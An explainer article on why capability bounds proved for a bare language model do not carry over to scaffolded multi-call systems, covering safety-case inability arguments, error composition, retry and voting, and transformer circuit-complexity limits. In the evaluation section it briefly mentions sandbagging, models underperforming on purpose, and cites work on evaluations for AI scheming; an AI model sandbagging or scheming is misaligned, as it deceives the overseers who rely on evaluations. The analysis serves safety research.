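# Why capability bounds proven for a bare model fail for scaffolded multi-call systems

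## What is a capability bound on a bare model, and what is later built around the model?

A capability bound is a claim that an AI model or system cannot do a stated thing, or cannot do it above a stated rate. Developers and regulators use these claims to judge whether a system is too weak to cause serious harm. Most of the claims are based on tests, but some can be proved, usually for a trained neural network by itself. The products people use are usually programs that run the network many times, keep records between runs and act on its output. A proof about the network can therefore be correct while the matching claim about the product is false.

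Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. A bare model is an LLM after training, with fixed weights (the numbers set during training) and without memory, tools or any program around it.

### Passes, calls and systems

The smallest thing a bare model does is a forward pass, one run of the network from its input to its next output token. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a few digits. The amount of computation in a pass depends on the input's length, not its difficulty. Sikka and Sikka (2025) report in *Hallucination Stations* that the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct performs 109,243,372,873 floating-point operations on any input of 17 tokens. A request to explain renewable energy takes the same number of operations as an algebra puzzle of the same length.

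A call is one request to the model and its reply. The network makes about 300 forward passes to write a 300-token reply, and each pass takes in the prompt plus everything the model has written so far.

Suppose a user asks a model to multiply two twenty-digit numbers and to reply with the product alone. The product has 39 or 40 digits, and those in the middle depend on nearly every digit of both numbers and on long runs of carries. The model has to produce each digit in turn, with no room to work anything out beforehand. If the user lets the model show its working, it can write down the partial products, add them up line by line and give the answer at the end. This intermediate text, which the model writes and then reads as input, is called a chain of thought. The user still makes only one call, but within it the results of earlier passes through the network become input to later ones, which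 makes the call a loop. A proof that the network cannot do a task in one pass therefore does not prove that the model cannot do it in one call.

Now suppose the user has two hundred such multiplications and writes a short program that calls the model repeatedly. Each prompt contains the list of problems, the contents of a notes file and a statement that any code in the reply will be run. The model replies with a line of Python. The program runs it in a code interpreter, adds the result to the notes file and calls the model again with the updated notes. The model has nothing from earlier calls except what the program puts in the prompt, so the notes file serves as external memory, which is storage outside the network that later calls can read. After enough rounds, the file holds two hundred correct products, though the network never carried out a long multiplication. It only had to write expressions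 and identify which problems remained.

The program in this example is a scaffold, ordinary software that builds prompts, calls the model, runs tools, stores results and decides what to call next. A scaffolded system is the model together with its scaffold, memory and tools. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses "scaffolding" in much the same way, for other software that users integrate with an AI system. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) had already tested agents, which are scaffolded systems that choose their own next action. These agents ran commands on a computer, wrote code and looked things up on the web.

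A forward pass, a call and a scaffolded system also differ as mathematical objects. A forward pass is a function f that takes a text and returns a probability for each possible next token. A call applies f repeatedly, adding one token to the text each time, until a stop token appears or the reply reaches its length limit. A scaffolded system alternates calls with ordinary code, which can be any program, so the input to the hundredth call may depend on all 99 earlier replies and on whatever the tools returned.

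### Why tests supply only lower bounds

A capability bound has the form "for every input in the set X, the probability that the output meets the goal G is at most ε", where ε is zero if the claim is that the model cannot meet G. The bound must also include a work budget, because a system that fails within one call may well succeed within a thousand. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines capability as the targets that a system can reach within given work budgets and input bounds.

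The words "for every" make the bound hard to test. One success shows that a system can do a task, but a failure may only mean that the attempt was a poor one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) therefore argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations, which are structured tests of a system's abilities, establish lower bounds, meaning that the system can do at least as much as it did in the test. They see no principled way to tell whether elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance, has succeeded. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the memory errors in one security benchmark, and 71% after other researchers built a better scaffold.

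*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) lists causes of poor attempts that are unrelated to the ability under test, including policy refusals, CAPTCHAs and infrastructure faults. Some of the 2023 agents failed tasks because they killed their own process or wrote, mid-sentence, the stop token their scaffold used to end a command. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The marking can also be wrong. *From Grind to Grasp* calls a test complete if it passes every output that meets the intended goal; an incomplete test records some good answers as failures. The paper calls a test sound if every output that passes it meets the goal. A pass on an unsound test is therefore weaker evidence for a lower bound than Barnett and Thiergart's account suggests.

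Philosophers distinguish competence from performance. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts their account, in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try", and a failed performance does not imply that the competence is missing. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that omits how the testers elicited the behaviour is really a claim about a testing configuration.

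*Open-World Evaluations* uses "upper bound" to mean the best performance that testers can bring out of agents under favourable conditions, with a person stepping in to clear obstacles. This is worth measuring, but as a capability bound it is still a lower bound, because a better set-up next year could exceed it.

Clymer and colleagues regard supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on worked examples of the task, as the gold standard for showing that a model lacks an ability. If the model still fails after this training, they count the failure as strong evidence that it lacks the ability, at least when using the strategies in the examples. This qualification is serious for scaffolded systems, because a model that fails at long multiplication after training on worked examples might still be able to write one line of Python to do the multiplication.

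A contributor to the online discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* distinguishes strict guarantees from probabilistic predictions of what a model can do, and thinks evaluations can provide only the predictions. Strict guarantees would hold even against elicitation techniques that nobody has invented yet. Proofs are attractive because they appear to offer such guarantees. A proof covers every input in its stated range, including inputs that no tester thought of.

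### Where the proofs come from, and what they are about

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise specification. For a neural network, the specification names a set of inputs and a property that the output must have for all of them, for instance that the next token is never a certain word when the prompt follows a certain template. The verifier analyzes the whole set at once, typically by computing the range of values each layer can produce, and either proves the property, finds a counterexample or stops without an answer. Such a proof covers one network with one set of weights, over one set of inputs, and normally for a single forward pass. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions, but says that current methods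 cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. Its list of things to verify includes scaffolding and containment measures, which are ordinary code, so a formal proof need not be about the network. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps verification among its priorities.

Mechanistic interpretability, the most ambitious branch of interpretability research, tries to reverse-engineer the circuits inside a network that compute its output. A circuit is a group of internal components that together do an identifiable job. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers have used the field's tools to identify circuits responsible for hallucination, the production of plausible but false answers. Such findings are empirical evidence that a mechanism is present. To prove that a network cannot produce a result, researchers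 would have to describe what its circuits compute and show that the rest of the network offers no other route to that result. The proof would cover only the computation that one set of weights carries out during a pass, so it would not cover a notes file or a code interpreter.

Architectural limits follow from the design of the network, whatever its weights. A network has a fixed number of layers, so one forward pass can perform only a limited number of sequential steps, and the total work is fixed once the length of the input is known. Sikka and Sikka estimate this total at roughly N² · d operations for an input of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, and argue that no model can correctly carry out a task that needs more. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the schoolbook method, for example, takes on the order of n³ steps, which exceeds N² · d if the matrices are large enough relative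 to the prompt. An architectural limit applies to a whole family of networks, which makes it the most general of these results. It also depends on the exact operation that the researchers counted.

Sikka and Sikka state their theorem for "an LLM, or an LLM-based agent", but they count the operations in the model's core step. An agent repeats that step and can hand work to other programs, so the count does not cover everything an agent does. They grant that several LLMs working together can achieve more. Vishal Sikka went further in an interview with *Wired*, reported in Futurism's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*. Although that headline, like the theorem, covers agents, he said that the limitation belongs to a "pure LLM" and that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations".

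### Inability arguments in safety cases

A capability bound bears most directly on a decision when it is part of a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for an argument, set out claim by claim and backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. The nuclear power and aviation industries have long used safety cases. A safety case states its objectives, arguments and evidence, and the scope within which the argument holds. A developer would typically present one before a major decision such as releasing a model.

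An inability argument is a safety-case argument that the system is too weak to cause the harm in question. Clymer and colleagues require the system to be unable to cause a catastrophe in any setting it could realistically be in, even on unmonitored servers with a great deal of computing power. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have since built on this work with a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks.

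In practice developers base these arguments on evaluations, so the problem of the poor attempt applies here too. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) notes in a footnote that developers could in theory argue inability from an understanding of the system instead. It gives what it calls a trivial example. From the architecture and training data of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, one can conclude that it cannot process audio.

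The conclusion is sound for the bare model. But a few lines of code could run a recording through a transcription program and pass the text to GPT-2, and the resulting system would accept audio. It would handle the recording badly because GPT-2 is a weak model, but the argument from architecture would no longer apply to the system. Balesni and colleagues see a related difficulty: as systems become more autonomous, they may acquire means of action they lacked, without anyone intending it.

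### Fine-tuning and scaffolding

After someone proves a bound on a model, developers can fine-tune the model or build scaffolding around it. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so any assurance based on a verification result or circuit analysis of the old weights must be established again for the new ones. An architectural limit still holds, because it never depended on the weights. Scaffolding leaves the weights unchanged, so every theorem about the network stays true. Buhl and colleagues treat the two separately in their sketch of a safety case. They set aside one margin for a year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting and another for additional training, and they call for a new safety case once developments have used up those margins.

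After fine-tuning, a careful reader can see that the proof no longer applies, because it is about the old network. Scaffolding leaves the network unchanged, so the reader gets no such warning. If a mathematician had proved that the model in the multiplication example cannot produce the middle digits of the product in a single pass, the proof would apply to every pass the network makes inside the program, but correct answers would still accumulate in the notes file.

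## When does a property of one call hold for a system of many calls?

The multiplication program repeats the same few steps, and so do far more elaborate agents. Let sₜ stand for everything the system has stored after t calls, such as the notes file and the list of problems. Each round then goes as follows:

- The scaffold builds a prompt from the stored state: xₜ = φ(sₜ).
- The model M returns a reply rₜ to that prompt.
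- The scaffold and tools turn the reply into a new state: sₜ₊₁ = U(sₜ, rₜ, eₜ), where eₜ is whatever the outside world adds, such as a web page or an error message.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, describe their system in nearly the same form, with a template that builds the prompt and "extractors" that take the next action and the next input from the reply. The loop ends when the task is complete or the system reaches a limit. If no limit applies to the path that feeds outputs back as inputs, the system may keep calling the model and its tools indefinitely, a fault that *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) calls an infinite agentic loop. The scaffold therefore controls the number of calls, which no theorem about M restricts.

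### Induction over the run

Suppose someone has proved that whenever a prompt lies in a set X, the reply lies in a set Y. X might contain all prompts that follow a certain template, and Y all replies that lack a certain command. To extend this result to a whole run, we need a set G of acceptable states that includes the starting state and that the loop never leaves. "The state is in G" is then an inductive invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so that it holds throughout the run. Three conditions are enough:

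1. The proof covers every prompt that the scaffold can deliver. If s is in G, then φ(s) is in X.
2. The other components preserve the property. Nothing that the scaffold's code, the tools or the outside world add can take the state out of G.
3. The property survives feedback. Writing a reply from Y into a state in G leaves the state in G.

The run starts in G. If the state is in G before a call, the prompt lies in X, so by the theorem the reply lies in Y. Neither the reply nor anything the tools add takes the state out of G, so the next call also starts in G. By induction, every reply in the run lies in Y.

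*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) contains a proof of this type for agents that must obey rules about the order of their tool calls. The invariant is that the trace, the record of all tool calls so far, satisfies the rules. A solver checks each proposed call, and the system adds it to the trace only if it complies. If the model produces no compliant call within a fixed number of tries, the system issues an error call. The proof requires no assumptions about the model's behaviour, because the solver checks every call the model proposes.

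Finding a suitable G is usually the hard part. It must be small enough for the proof to cover every prompt that can arise from it, yet large enough that the loop cannot leave it. This is difficult even for ordinary program loops, where all the code can be inspected. In *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025), language models often solved the separate conditions for such a loop but struggled to combine them into one valid invariant.

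### How each condition can fail

The proof may not cover the prompts the model receives. Suppose a verifier has proved that the model in the multiplication program always replies with a line of arithmetic whenever the problem list in its prompt contains only digits and multiplication signs. A user then pastes in a list from a spreadsheet, and one cell contains the comment "delete the old results first". The first prompt is already outside X, so the theorem is still true but implies nothing about the reply.

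*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong et al., 2026) proposes that safety-critical agents check for this problem while they run. In the paper's example of a care robot, a software layer compares the estimated state of the world with the states engineers certified the robot for, and blocks any part of the plan that falls outside them. Each layer has an assume-guarantee contract, which says what the layer guarantees as long as its inputs meet stated assumptions.

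Tools can break the property even when the model behaves as proved. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) examines tools that carry out an action and then report an error or time out. For example, a model may be proven never to order a payment that is already recorded as made. If a payment goes through but the bank's server times out, the scaffold may record a failure. The model can then order the payment again without violating the theorem, and the customer pays twice. The paper's remedy is a wrapper around the tool that checks whether the action has already taken effect before allowing a retry.

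In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured failures caused by feedback. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with integers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

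To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even very large models that stayed almost perfect when the history was correct. Accuracy measured on a correct history therefore does not carry over to a run in which the model reads its own mistakes. The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering. It also depends on the task. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models from the same family could maintain a counter even though the running total had failed, because the counter only went up by one at each step.

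Mistakes in the history lower a system's performance, but feedback can also raise it above a proven or measured limit, and that effect matters more for capability bounds. Sinha and colleagues also asked models to add up the numbers for several words in a single reply. Without a chain of thought, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, the version that writes out its reasoning first and so gets feedback within a single call, managed over 100.

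### How bounds grow with the number of calls

Even if all three conditions hold, a bound may allow a small amount of something on each call, such as a small chance of failure. The effect over a whole run depends on how these amounts combine.

If every call obeys a limit, the maximum over all calls obeys it too. For example, if no reply exceeds 4,000 tokens, the longest of 10,000 replies is still at most 4,000 tokens. A guarantee without exceptions, such as "no reply contains this command", also holds for every reply in the system if an induction shows that each call keeps it whenever all earlier calls did. Opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no human-readable intermediate step, doesn't grow with the number of calls either, provided that calls pass on their results only as readable text. But a property of each reply may not hold for the replies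 combined. The 10,000 replies could add up to 40 million tokens, and a scaffold that joins them could assemble a forbidden command from two harmless halves.

Small chances of failure roughly add up across calls. If each call fails with probability 1 in 10,000, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 100 calls. Over 10,000 calls it is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%, yet a tester who tried a few hundred calls would probably see no failures. If the failures might not be independent, the sum of the individual chances is still a valid upper limit, but over 10,000 calls that sum is 100%, so the limit is uninformative. Bensalem and colleagues use a bound of this type, the Fréchet–Bonferroni bound, which needs only each component's probability and is informative only when each component is reliable enough.

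Differential privacy is the best model of a bound that grows at a known rate. An analysis of a database is ε-differentially private if changing one person's data changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives an example of why repetition matters. An employer that pays for health benefits may see how many employees are receiving prenatal care. One count reveals little about any individual, but if the count rises on the day a new employee starts, the two counts together suggest that she is pregnant.

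The basic composition theorem limits this loss of privacy. Together, k analyses with parameters ε₁ to εₖ have the parameter ε₁ + … + εₖ. If the analyses use independent randomness, the probability of a whole sequence of outputs is the product of the separate probabilities. Changing one person's data therefore changes this product by a factor of at most e^ε₁ × … × e^εₖ, which equals e^(ε₁ + … + εₖ).

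Steinke shows that no smaller total works in every case, because some sequences of outputs reach the limit exactly. In his example, however, this requires all k random noise terms to be positive, which happens with probability 1 in 2^k. Anyone willing to ignore such rare events can use the advanced composition theorem. For k analyses with the same ε and a small allowance δ′ for rare events, *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) gives the total as

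ε′ = √(2k ln(1/δ′)) · ε + kε(e^ε − 1).

For 10,000 analyses with ε = 0.001 each, the basic theorem gives a total ε of 10, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of about 22,000. With δ′ at one in a million, the advanced theorem gives a total ε of about 0.54, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.7. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) derives exactly how much privacy can degrade over k analyses.

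These theorems suit loops because they also cover adaptive composition, in which each analysis may depend on the outputs of earlier ones. According to *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions (Long Version)* (2023), this dependence does not worsen the bound. *Advanced Probabilistic Couplings for Differential Privacy* (2016) turns advanced composition into a proof rule for program loops. A designer can therefore choose a total privacy loss and divide it among the calls, which Steinke compares to a monetary budget. The total would no longer limit the privacy loss if another part of the system exposed the data, for example if the scaffold copied the raw data into its notes file. The guarantee also depends on privacy loss being an amount that each analysis adds to. The ability to do long multiplication is not such an amount, so a designer cannot divide it among calls.

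Errors that multiply from call to call can grow much faster than errors that add. Suppose a system feeds a number back through the model, and each call multiplies the error in that number by 1.1. After 100 calls, the error is 1.1^100, or about 13,800, times its original size. With a factor of 1.01, it would be 2.7 times its original size, and with 0.9 it would almost have vanished. So a bound on the error of one call is of little use without a bound on how much later calls amplify it.

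How fast errors grow over a run depends on the type of output. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) studies systems that learn to copy an expert. Errors grow at most polynomially with the length of the run when the actions are discrete tokens, but can grow exponentially when the actions are continuous quantities, such as a steering angle, even if the expert and the physical system are both stable.

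Combining components can expand the set of functions a system can compute without limit. A NAND gate takes two bits and outputs 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. It can do nothing else, so its capability bound is very tight. But four NAND gates can detect whether two bits differ, nine can add two bits and a carry, and two that feed into each other can store a bit. With enough of them, engineers can build a computer. Each gate still computes only NAND, and the new functions come from connecting the outputs of some gates to the inputs of others.

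A scaffold can extend what a model computes by calling it repeatedly. Even if every forward pass stays within TC0, the class of problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size with majority gates, a long enough chain of passes may compute functions outside that class. A claim that a model cannot carry out some computation is usually about the set of functions it can compute in one pass, so the same claim can be false for a system that makes many passes.

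### Checking and retrying

The probability of completing a chain of steps is also a product. Suppose a model gets each step of a 1,000-step task right with probability 0.99, independently. It completes the whole task with probability 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%. By Sinha and colleagues' general formula, a model with per-step accuracy p can complete about ln s / ln p steps with probability s. At 99% accuracy, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9%, 693.

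A proof that the model's accuracy per step cannot exceed 99% does not rule out success on the 1,000-step task when the model is used in a scaffold. Suppose the model reaches 99%, and the scaffold has a perfect checker and allows up to three independent attempts at each step. A step fails only if all three attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million. The whole run succeeds with probability 0.999999^1,000, or about 99.9%. The model itself is no more accurate, and the scaffold makes only about 1,010 calls on average instead of 1,000.

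Meyerson and colleagues achieved a similar effect by voting, without a checker. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return one move and the resulting position. The scaffold kept sampling replies until one answer was k votes ahead of every other.

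If the model is right with probability p, and all its errors are votes for the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k), where k is the required lead in votes. For p = 0.99 and k = 3, about one step in a million is wrong, so a million-step run has only about a one-in-three chance of having no errors. With k = 4, that chance is about 99%. The lead needed for a reliable run grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

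The researchers used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model whose short replies were wrong about once in 1,000 steps, and set k to 3. The system made every move correctly, whereas earlier systems had gone wrong within a few hundred steps. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, so the experiment shows how voting can improve execution but doesn't test planning.

### When errors are correlated

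Retrying helps much less if attempts at the same step tend to fail together. Suppose the 1% error rate includes, on average, one step in 1,000 that the model gets wrong on every attempt. Retrying can fix the other errors but not these, so even with a perfect checker and unlimited attempts, the 1,000-step run succeeds only about 37% of the time.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) assumes that errors are independent because the attempts use different random seeds and sampling temperatures, which vary the choice of tokens. But every attempt uses the same weights, so a misconception stored in them can affect all of the samples. The size of this effect varies. Meyerson and colleagues ran 10,000 sampled steps twice, and no step went wrong both times. But in the full puzzle, one step needed 18 rounds of voting. Pairs of wrong votes also occurred more often than independence would predict, until the scaffold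 began to discard replies that were too long or badly formatted.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, found a much stronger correlation between agents' failures. In a preregistered test of 18,000 missions, one agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same model, mistral-small-24b, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. Some of this correlation could come from the first agent's mistakes reaching the second. But it fell when the second agent used a different model, which suggests that the two copies also share weaknesses. Whether that different model came from the same vendor or another one made no significant further difference.

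Different models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one is wrong. For four pairs of models on a set of difficult science questions, that rate ranges from 2.1% to 46.5%.

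Assuming that repeated attempts are independent can greatly overestimate how often a system succeeds. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) cites figures from the company Verdent, whose coding agent solved 76.1% of a set of software problems on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. Independent attempts would have solved 98.6%. Yang argues that the failed attempt stays in the prompt and makes the next one worse. His model fits the 81.2% figure almost perfectly, but he chose its one free parameter to match that figure, so the fit is not evidence for his explanation.

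Yang also gives results for agents that started afresh on each attempt, and these fell even further short. One of them, USEagent, solved 49.5% of its problems within five attempts, where independence predicts 86.7%. Yang attributes this to differences in difficulty between problems, which could also explain Verdent's shortfall. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the mathematics. On a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged across a benchmark with enough very hard problems, that chance falls much more slowly, as a power law.

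### When the checker is imperfect

Suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also 10% of wrong ones. Once it accepts a wrong answer, the scaffold moves on and the model can't retry that step. About 99.9% of accepted answers are right, so only about 36% of 1,000-step runs are entirely correct, however many attempts the scaffold allows. If the checker accepts only 1% of wrong answers, that rises to about 90%. Wrongly rejecting right answers does less harm, because the model can try again.

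Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on programming problems. They used a benchmark's ordinary tests as the checker, then ran a larger set of hidden tests on the programs that passed. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones. Often, a weaker model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

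Adding checkers helps only to the extent that their errors differ. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) cites a proof that a program given only the checkers' reports cannot determine whether the checkers agreed independently or relied on the same evidence.

An imperfect checker therefore limits what retrying can achieve, but the limit depends on the checker as well as the model. Stroebl and colleagues note that proof checkers in mathematics never accept a wrong proof. Some other tasks also have a reliable check, such as whether a password opens an account. If a developer replaces a weak set of tests with a reliable check, the limit rises even though the model stays the same.

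## What happens to architectural limits when a model can reread its own output?

Nearly all LLMs are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of similar layers. The best-known architectural limit on transformers is that a single forward pass can only solve problems in the class TC0. How far many passes can go beyond that class depends on how many steps the model writes down and rereads.

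### Why one pass stays within TC0

A circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. A problem is in TC0 if circuits of one fixed depth can solve it for every input length n, with size growing no faster than some fixed power of n. Each gate in these circuits computes either the NOT of one input or the AND, OR or majority vote of any number of inputs.

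A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention scores the current position and every earlier one for relevance to the current position, turns the scores into weights, and uses them to average the numbers at those positions. A feed-forward step then transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the numbers at the final position determine the next token.

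The proof replaces each of these operations with a small circuit, as Kolaitis and Sengupta explain in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). Adding or multiplying two numbers of about log n bits takes a circuit of fixed depth. Averaging n such numbers is harder, but majority gates can do it at fixed depth too. The circuit handles all positions in parallel, so a longer input needs more gates but no more depth. If the circuit for one layer were 50 gates deep, the circuit for an 80-layer network would be 4,000 gates deep at any input length.

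The result depends on the model's numerical precision. Theorists usually allow about log n bits per number, which is enough to represent a position in the input or an average over all positions. With a constant number of bits, the class shrinks to AC0, which is TC0 without majority gates. Unlimited precision would make transformers more powerful, but no real machine has it.

The bound also depends on the type of attention. Real LLMs use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. Theorists also study averaging hard attention, which divides the weight equally among the positions with the highest score, and unique hard attention, which selects a single position. The TC0 result covers softmax and averaging hard attention, and models with unique hard attention stay within AC0.

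Rounding also affects what can be proven. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, point out that earlier proofs rounded a sum only at the end, whereas real chips round after each addition. With rounding at every step, they proved the TC0 result for fixed-point numbers but left it open for floating-point numbers of logarithmic precision.

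*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a transformer of fixed depth stays within the TC0 limit even if its width, the count of numbers per token, grows as a power of the input length n.

How much the limit excludes is a matter of conjecture. Most researchers believe that TC0 is much smaller than P, the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n (polynomial time). But Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has proved the two classes different. If they are equal, the theorem is still true, but it doesn't rule out any problem in P.

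### Composing permutations one at a time

The standard example of a problem that probably lies outside TC0 is keeping track of five objects through a long series of rearrangements. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) writes a rearrangement, or permutation, as five digits, such as 42315. Let each digit give the place that an object comes from. Then 42315 moves the fourth object to first place and the first to fourth, and leaves the others alone. Here are four permutations, with the running result written down after each:

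| Permutation | Row of objects afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 42315 | D B C A E |
| 23451 | B C A E D |
| 13254 | B A C D E |
| 51234 | E B A C D |

To write each row, the model needs only the row above and the next permutation in the list. Five objects have 120 possible orders and there are 120 permutations, so a table of 14,400 entries covers every case, however long the list is. Attention can find the next permutation by counting the rows already written. Each step therefore stays within the limit on one pass, and after n steps the model has composed n permutations.

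Without the written rows, the model has to give the final order in one pass. In 1986 David Barrington proved that every problem in a class called NC1 can be translated into composing a list of permutations of five objects. NC1 contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input. If NC1 is larger than TC0, as most researchers believe, no fixed-depth transformer can compose arbitrarily long lists in one pass.

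Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this problem. Even shallow ones did well with a chain of thought, but without it most were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing among five numbers. To check whether the chain merely gave the models more to learn from, the researchers trained a third group to predict the intermediate results but not read them back. This group did worse than the models that wrote the results down, so the extra training information does not account for the whole gain.

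### How the range grows with the number of steps

A chain of thought whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input length n does not let a model solve any new problems. For an input of a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20. If the model could write only 0 or 1 at each step, there would be 2²⁰, or about a million, possible chains of 20 steps, and a circuit could try all of them at once. Each branch takes one chain and checks that the model would have written every token in it. Only one branch passes the check, and the circuit outputs that branch's answer. Li and colleagues use this argument to show that the model stays in TC0, because the number of branches grows only as a power of n and the depth stays fixed. If the chain were as long as the input, there would be 2ⁿ branches, too many for a circuit of polynomial size.

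Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer that generates about n intermediate steps on an input of length n can do anything that a Turing machine, the standard idealized computer, can do in n steps. They also proved that it cannot solve problems that take much more than n² steps. The run consists of about 2n passes, counting those that read the input, and each pass compares its position with at most 2n others, so an ordinary program could reproduce the run in about 4n² basic operations, apart from logarithmic factors.

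With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. The counting argument shows that they can't solve more, because the square of a polynomial is still a polynomial. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that they can solve all of P by having a transformer simulate a Turing machine, with one token for each step. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, which the network has no room to store, so each token records only the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to get that position, then finds the symbol the machine wrote when it was last there.

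Kolaitis and Sengupta collect these and later results, each of which holds for a particular variant of the model:

| Steps for an input of length n | Attention and precision | What the model can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | Softmax or averaging hard attention, logarithmic precision | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Softmax attention, logarithmic precision | Only problems in TC0 |
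| Proportional to n | Averaging hard attention, logarithmic precision | Everything that takes about n steps on a Turing machine, and nothing that takes much more than n² |
| Polynomial in n | Averaging hard attention, logarithmic precision | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Softmax attention, logarithmic precision | Everything that a Turing machine can compute |

The constructions for linear and polynomial chains also need small changes to the standard transformer, for example in how it normalizes numbers between layers. The upper limits in those rows apply with or without the changes.

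The last row assumes that the model can read back a chain of any length. Real models can take in only a limited amount of text, called the context window, so one call cannot run forever. A scaffold with external memory can continue the work in a new call. In the permutation example, it would have to carry over only the latest row and the rest of the list.

The extra power comes from recording intermediate results in the tokens. A model that writes a long row of dots before answering also makes many passes, but the dots carry no results from one pass to the next. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem on width also covers this case, so a model with polynomially many filler tokens stays in TC0.

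### One long chain or many short ones

A scaffold can make a thousand calls in sequence, passing the result of each to the next, or it can send the same prompt a thousand times and take a vote. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods on a graph problem. The model receives a list of connections between points and has to say which of two targets is connected to a starting point.

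One chain of polynomial length can solve a graph connectivity problem, whereas a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does hardly better than a coin flip on large graphs. Each short chain takes a fixed number of passes, so it stays in TC0. A circuit can run all the chains in parallel and take the vote with one more majority gate, so the whole procedure is also in TC0. The proof of this gap relies on the conjecture that graph connectivity is not in TC0.

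This theorem covers only chains of constant length, and it shows only that the number of short chains must grow faster than any polynomial. The claim that one long chain can match exponentially many short ones comes from a simplified model of the chain of thought. In this model, an algorithm learns about the graph only by querying the neighbours of one point at a time. Suppose the graph consists of two separate paths of length L with scrambled labels, and the algorithm must identify which target lies at the other end of the starting point's path. With at most (L − 2)/2 queries, it is right exactly half the time, and a vote among any number of such runs is no better.

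The exponential gap appears in graphs with a series of d junctions, each offering a short route and one twice as long. The algorithm can't tell the two routes apart in advance, so a run with too few questions reaches the end only if it guesses right unusually often. The number of short runs needed for a reliable vote grows exponentially with d. Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved that real transformers work within this simplified model.

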